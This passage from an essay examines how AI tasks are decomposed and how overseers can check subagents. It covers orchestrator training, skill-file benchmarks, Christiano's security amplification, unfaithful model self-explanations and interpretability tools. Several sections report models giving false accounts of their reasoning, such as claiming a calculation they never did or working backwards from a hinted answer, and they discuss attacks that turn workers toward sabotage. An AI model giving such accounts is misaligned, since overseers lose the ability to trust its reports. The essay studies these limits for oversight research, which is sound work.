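
With GPT-5, the human-written design added 39.5 points, which is good evidence that the decomposition was the hand-written part in these systems. Some of that gain may come from leaving the final comparison to Python rather than from dividing the work. The researchers also cut ADAS's search on this task from its usual 30 rounds to 10 because GPT-5 was expensive, so a longer search might have found a better design.

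A more important limit is that the people who designed the pipeline also wrote the puzzles. They had a program that calculated every correct answer, so they already knew all the steps. Nobody has such a program for choosing a good experiment. The result supports the escape argument's premise that people can state the top of the tree, but only for a task whose structure they created. With tacit expertise, finding the structure may take most of the effort.

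### Training an orchestrator

Moonshot responded to the 100 lines of if-else code by training a model to do the organising. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model the company released in January, describes the method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The orchestrator receives a task and either uses tools itself or creates subagents, which work at the same time and return their results. Training then updates the orchestrator according to how well the whole run went, but not the subagents, which are fixed copies from an earlier stage of training.

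Keeping the subagents fixed avoids the credit assignment problem that Dai raised in 2018. Training only the orchestrator removes the need to identify which agent made a mistake, and the orchestrator learns to delegate in ways that work with the subagents it has.

The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term measures the quality of the final result. Early in training, an orchestrator can easily end up doing everything itself, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. It could earn this reward by creating many subagents with no useful work, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, after which only the final result counts.

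The method also limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the count is 41, although the agents take 63 steps in total. Sharing the same work evenly would reduce the count to 22, but adding a fourth subagent without shortening the 40-step job would leave it at 41.

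People still designed the rewards by hand and built training tasks, such as large file downloads, that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. But none of the prompts told the model to split the work. One round of training also covers many subjects, while a knowledge engineer had to start again for each one.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with subagents. A single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the gain was possible without subagents. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts into a table, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0% with subagents, and the version with subagents reached a given score at least three times as fast. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having subagents. *Reinforcement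 Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, adds that Moonshot has not published the full algorithm, so other researchers can't easily reproduce the result.

Kimi K2.5 did less well in an outside test. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators, which divided up eight kinds of task, chose subagents from a shared pool and combined the results, but could not use tools or answer alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best average score, 50.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 43.5. Kimi K2.5 came ninth with 32.8, even though it ran the most subagents at once. The rules differed from those it had trained under, which may have hurt its score, but its training evidently did not give it enough general skill at dividing work to make up for being a weaker model.

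Choosing their own splits seemed to help the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 23.8 alone and 33.1 as an orchestrator, and no model in the pool averaged more than 24.4 alone. But Gao and colleagues did not give the single agents an equal computing budget, so extra computation may explain part of the difference. The orchestrators did worst at combining the subagents' results when a language model graded their work. A good list of subtasks is therefore not enough if the orchestrator can't put the answers together.

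Newer training methods reward more of the process. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator on cost and on whether its plans are complete enough to carry out, as well as on the final result. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator writes each subagent's goal, context, tools and budget, and can revise them while the subagent works. The subagents' feedback then helps train the orchestrator. This could prevent some of the losses when an orchestrator leaves out a fact the subagent needs.

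None of these comparisons used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well choose better decompositions without special training. For models up to about GPT-5.4, the evidence is that software can design useful ones for searching and collecting, but people did much better when they already understood the task's structure.

### Skill files

People also write down how to do the subtasks. A skill file contains instructions for a type of task, written mostly in plain English and sometimes accompanied by scripts or examples. An agent sees a short description of each file and opens the ones that look relevant. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025.

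*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files on 87 tasks from eight fields. Nearly all the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. Across 18 combinations of models and agent software, files that people had selected and checked raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, which pretraining probably covers better.

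One task was to use river-flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill file, agents made up thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With a file that named the US Geological Survey's standard distribution and the functions for fitting it, they passed 68.5% of the time. That information is published, and any hydrologist could state it in a minute. The models had probably seen it in pretraining and needed only a prompt to use it. Large gains from skill files therefore don't show that anyone has captured tacit knowledge.

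The average gain is also higher than ordinary users should expect, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks where the files made no measurable difference and chose files from the top quarter for quality.

They then tested whether agents could write the files themselves. One session studied the task and wrote instructions without solving it, and a fresh session tried to solve it with those instructions:

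| System | No skill file | Agent's own file | File selected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Many agents never read the instructions that agents had written, so the loss may not mean that the instructions themselves were harmful. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the solver didn't open or mention the file. In some Claude Code runs, writing the file used up effort that should have gone into the task. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the benchmark in which the loss was only 1.3 points, so the size of the loss seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

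Some of the agents' files did contain bad advice. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, one file contained an emphatic statement that the measurements were in millimetres, along with a script to convert them. The solver ran the script without questioning it in both attempts, and its answers were wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Even this example is not clear-cut, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres too.

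*SkillGenBench* (2026) points out another limit. The agent in this experiment wrote instructions for a task it had already seen and used them immediately, but a useful library has to help with tasks its author has not seen.

Agents do better when they can improve a file over several attempts. *Skill∞* (October 2026) starts with a generic file and optimises it automatically. On SkillsBench, its files reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for files selected by people, 45.5% with no file and 42.9% for files that agents wrote in one go. The optimised files were specific to each task, so they may not help as much with new tasks. In the tutoring study, GPT-4o also wrote better guidance when it had experts' conversations to learn from. A model asked to write down a skill from scratch has much the same difficulty as an expert in an interview, and both do better when they can work from cases.

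### Maintaining skill files and rules

Skill files can fail in some of the same ways as MYCIN's rules. Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when agents had the selected files. On an exam-scheduling task, a general recipe displaced a simpler approach that worked better, and the pass rate fell by 7.4 points. Li and colleagues blame files that prescribe one correct procedure but omit when it applies. MYCIN's tetracycline rule had the same fault, since it left out the reason a physician would need to judge when to break it.

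Files may also interfere with one another as they accumulate. Tasks with two or three files gained 19.0 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. These were different tasks, so something other than the number of files may explain the gap. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about building large libraries. The researchers counted about 37,000 public skill files in January 2026 and about two million later. The average quality score was 6.2 out of 12.

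The main difference from rules is that a language model can fill in the obvious steps, whereas MYCIN's inference engine could use only what its rules contained. This probably explains why short files worked well. The shortest quarter of files raised pass rates by 19.0 points, while the longest raised them by only 0.7, though just five tasks had files that long. An author can therefore write down only the few things the model would get wrong, which makes both the first draft and later corrections much less work.

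This depends on how capable the model is and on the agent software. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model in the test, gained only 4.1 points from the same files, while Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in another program, OpenHands. An inference engine tried every relevant rule in the same way each time, whereas an agent may ignore a file, misread it or follow bad advice that it had the knowledge to question. Maintainers therefore have to run the agent again to check a correction, rather than just read the new wording.

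The skill-file format is only about a year old, so there is no long maintenance record to compare with XCON's, in which about half the rules changed every year. Skill files will need updating when products change, as XCON's rules did. They can also become unnecessary as models improve, which XCON's rules did not, because the interpreter that ran them never gained any knowledge of computers. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.7% without skill files, compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.7, and adding skill files raised its score by less. If newer models continue this pattern, part of maintaining skill files will be deleting instructions the model no longer needs.

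## Can an overseer check a subtask that a model answers by intuition?

A short skill file works because the model fills in what the author left out. An overseer can read the file but not what the model adds to it. The same is true of any subtask that leaves room for the model's judgement.

In the infection example, an overseer could ask a subagent whether the patient's chart mentions a urinary catheter. Anyone can check the reply against the chart in a minute. But the reply would leave out whatever a good physician notices by reading the whole chart, as MYCIN's rules did. The overseer could instead hand over the chart and ask how the bacteria got in. A capable model may answer that better than any list of small questions would, but its answer is about as hard to check as a specialist's hunch.

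### Why Christiano wanted small inputs

Christiano also wanted to keep subtasks small for security. In *Universality and security amplification*, he defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a cooperative worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Showing the argument to ten copies of the worker doesn't help, because all ten would fall for it. He proposed breaking every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

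He measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a person would be to produce it when choosing questions at random. If that probability is µ(Q), the complexity of question Q is:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Half the time, the person thinks of a random question and then picks one of its sub-questions. "When did it happen?" is a sub-question of many questions, so it is likely to be picked and therefore counts as simple. If every question has 16 sub-questions, a sub-question is simpler than the original as long as anyone who sees only the sub-question has at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. The safety argument therefore relies on workers not knowing what their answers are for, the same isolation that kept information about the earthquake from the alarm subagent.

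People can test simple questions in bulk. Ten people who each wrote one every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year. Christiano guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions would not contain an attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10^30.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders calculates how little such a worker could see. An input with 10^8 possibilities is about ten words of ordinary English or six pixels of a greyscale image. Even 10^30 is only about 38 words or 24 pixels. He adds that a list of the worker's replies to every possible input could replace the worker. Under this plan, he says, people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would then learn from that. This is very close to knowledge engineering,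 so the expert-systems precedent applies more to this version of amplification than to any other.

Christiano accepted that translations get worse if no translator sees a whole sentence, and that after enough rounds the overseer may know no French and have to suggest a dictionary. As in the exchange with Dai, he proposed relying on outside information to address this.

Christiano also thought that limiting inputs to a small size might rule out less than it seems to. In one game, two debaters try to convince a judge about what a picture shows. One says that it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and so on until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. He played the game three times and found that the honest debater could win quite easily. In Ought's work with film reviews,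 however, many true claims failed because no short quotation proved them. This suggests that justifying an intuition in small steps is often harder than in the cat example.

In most current systems, by contrast, subagents read whole documents and web pages. This lets them use what they learned in pretraining but also exposes them to pages written to mislead them.

### Summarising a book in pieces

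Even without an attacker, an overseer has to know whether the answers are good. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could supervise a long task by judging only its pieces. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to summarise novels. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at once and the training books averaged over 100,000 words, so a fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book.

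People either wrote summaries for the model to imitate or chose the better of two that it had written. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of other summaries. Having people read the whole book would have made each judgement over 50 times as expensive.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step. People could be fairly satisfied with each piece and still get a poor summary of the book, because errors at one level carried over into the next.

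The model reported a marriage proposal in one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* because somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only that passage. Anyone checking the summary against the same passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes spread thinly through a book, such as a slow build-up of resentment. Each hint may be too minor for a chapter summary, so every summary could be acceptable even though the book's main theme is lost. Isolated facts were easy to check, because a reader could trace each one through the tree of summaries to the original passage.

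Current models can read a whole novel at once and would presumably understand that he wants to dance. But a checker with ten minutes to judge a summary still can't read the book.

### Splitting the answer instead of the task

Another approach is to let the model do the whole task and then split its answer for inspection. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried this with faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. They had each program rewritten as smaller functions that together behaved the same way, errors included, and then asked people to repair it.

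Wu and colleagues had used a fixed rule to cut up their books. Wen and colleagues had a model learn from people's attempts which splits are useful. They gave each split a score:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(t) dt

Here eval(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after a person has worked on it for time t, so a split scores well if people fix the program quickly and thoroughly. GPT-4 then received five pairs of better and worse splits, with people's comments on them, and used these to criticise, revise and rank new splits.

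The study took 177 hours and involved 30 programmers, of whom 11 were experts. These are the shares of 30 programs that they fully repaired:

| | Original program | Program with learned split |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Wen and colleagues describe this as solving 33.3% more problems, but the difference is 33.3 percentage points, and the non-experts repaired more than twice as many. They also worked 3.3 times as fast, needing 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass an average of 68% of the tests. The gains on easy problems were very small.

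A good split could reveal a mistake in the whole approach. One program was meant to solve a problem about a set of doors, and its split version had one function for a single door and another for all of them. This made it clear that the program handled each door separately, although the doors in the problem affected one another.

When people compared two splits without trying the repair, they chose the one that would help them more 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given examples, chose correctly 78.1% of the time. This suggests that people may struggle to design the top of the tree unaided, but it is encouraging if a model can help them.

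Checking was easier in this experiment because the programmers could run tests, and because Wen and colleagues did not try errors designed to be subtle or misleading. A program is also completely explicit, so an overseer can inspect it without knowing how the model came up with it. But a judgement that one experiment looks more promising than another has no separate functions, so to break it into parts the overseer has to ask the model for its reasons, and those have to be the reasons that actually produced the judgement.

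### What models say about their own reasoning

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced which internal features activate one another when Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes adding the columns and carrying the 1.

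Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. In another test, the model claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign that it had. When a user hinted at the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

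In the Dreyfus brothers' account, experts fall back on their teacher's rules when questioned, and the answer about carrying the 1 resembles those rules. But similar results don't show that people and models go wrong for the same reason. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a second computation, after the answer, and that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever led to the answer. If the explanation leaves out a cause, a transcript can't show whether the second computation ignored the cause or used it without mentioning it.

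Inaccurate explanations may still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict what the first will do in similar cases. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Beyond a modest level of ability, however, larger models did not consistently give better explanations.

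Training can improve self-reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models became good at making a decision long before they could accurately report how they made it, and then the accurate reports appeared quite suddenly. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that when training changed a model's behaviour, its explanations matched the new behaviour better than the fixed examples it had learned from. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models can accurately report some of their internal states, but only inconsistently. An overseer who can't tell which reports are accurate gains little from them.

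Some researchers doubt that any of this is introspection. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a model describes its own activations better than another model can only because it already works with them, while the other model has to learn to interpret them. But the accuracy of the report matters more to an overseer than whether it counts as introspection.

A broader test of accuracy comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, who looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and found its causes by experiment. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a script containing this function:

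randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The random number lies between 0 and 1, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma answered 2 to 9, and got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" caused most of these errors. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", Gemma got the range wrong only once in 30 attempts.

They then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved a lot, but did not clearly outperform Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same transcripts. When two small models were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. So the training taught facts about behaviour that an outsider could learn equally well. Training models to write open explanations was riskier. On new cases, the trained models' explanations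 helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

All the models in these prediction tests are well behind the best of late 2026, whose explanations may be better.

### Checking answers without reasons

An overseer may not need to know the reasons for an answer to check it. In TasteVal, the score showed whether Opus 5.5 had chosen a good experiment, so nobody had to know why it made that choice. Goldberg could likewise compare clinicians' judgments with their patients' actual diagnoses without asking how the clinicians had made those judgments.

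But a good record takes many cases to establish. If a subagent makes no mistakes in 300 representative cases, you can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a mistake. Collecting that many cases is practical for contest programs, but not for research plans that take years to succeed or fail, or for decisions where a single mistake would be a disaster. The record is also weak evidence about inputs unlike the ones tested, which an attacker would look for.

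The overseer could compare the answers of several subagents instead. Copies of one model share many errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. If the overseer had put Gemma's 30 attempts to a vote, the wrong range would probably have won easily. Changing something that should have made no difference exposed the error. An overseer could do the same by giving each copy a differently worded version of the subtask and treating disagreement as a sign that the answer depends on the wording.

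This kind of test is much easier to run on a model than on a human expert, who would remember the case the second time. An investigation by Karvonen and colleagues took between 5 and 15 such experiments and cost one or two dollars. But somebody has to think of the right edit, and the test will miss a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer under every rewording.

A stronger model could check the subtask, and a weaker model that people trust could check the stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how well such chains might work using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the points. In the paper's numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the system being overseen was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and less often when the gap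 was larger. These estimates come from a mathematical model of oversight, so they don't show how often a physician or a programmer would miss a subagent's mistake.

### Looking inside the model

The addition example shows that researchers can sometimes discover what a model fails to report. They can also test their findings by changing the model's internal state. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas and answers "Austin". Anthropic replaced those features with ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the answer, the replacement should have made no difference.

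But this takes a few hours of human work even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and captures only a fraction of the model's computation. An overseer with thousands of subtasks needs a quicker method.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes with, into readable text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English-speaking user in Russian. The descriptions showed it treating the user as Russian, which led the researchers to training data with translated prompts but untranslated replies.

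In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can earn the reward without being true. It only has to give the second copy enough information to identify the activation, just as "the man in the red hat" can pick out the right person even if the hat is orange. They acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers backed up each of their main findings with another method. An overseer who reads thousands of descriptions a day would not have time to do that for each one.

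Karvonen and colleagues tested this method and two other tools for reading activations. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the transcript, with or without a tool's help, whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a model to hide a secret, which stood out because it was foreign to the conversation. In ordinary cases, the cause of the model's behaviour was usually a detail already in the prompt.

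The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both that detail and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. An overseer who wants to know why a subagent prefers one experiment would have the same difficulty, because the text might mention the sample size and the preference without showing whether the sample size was the reason.
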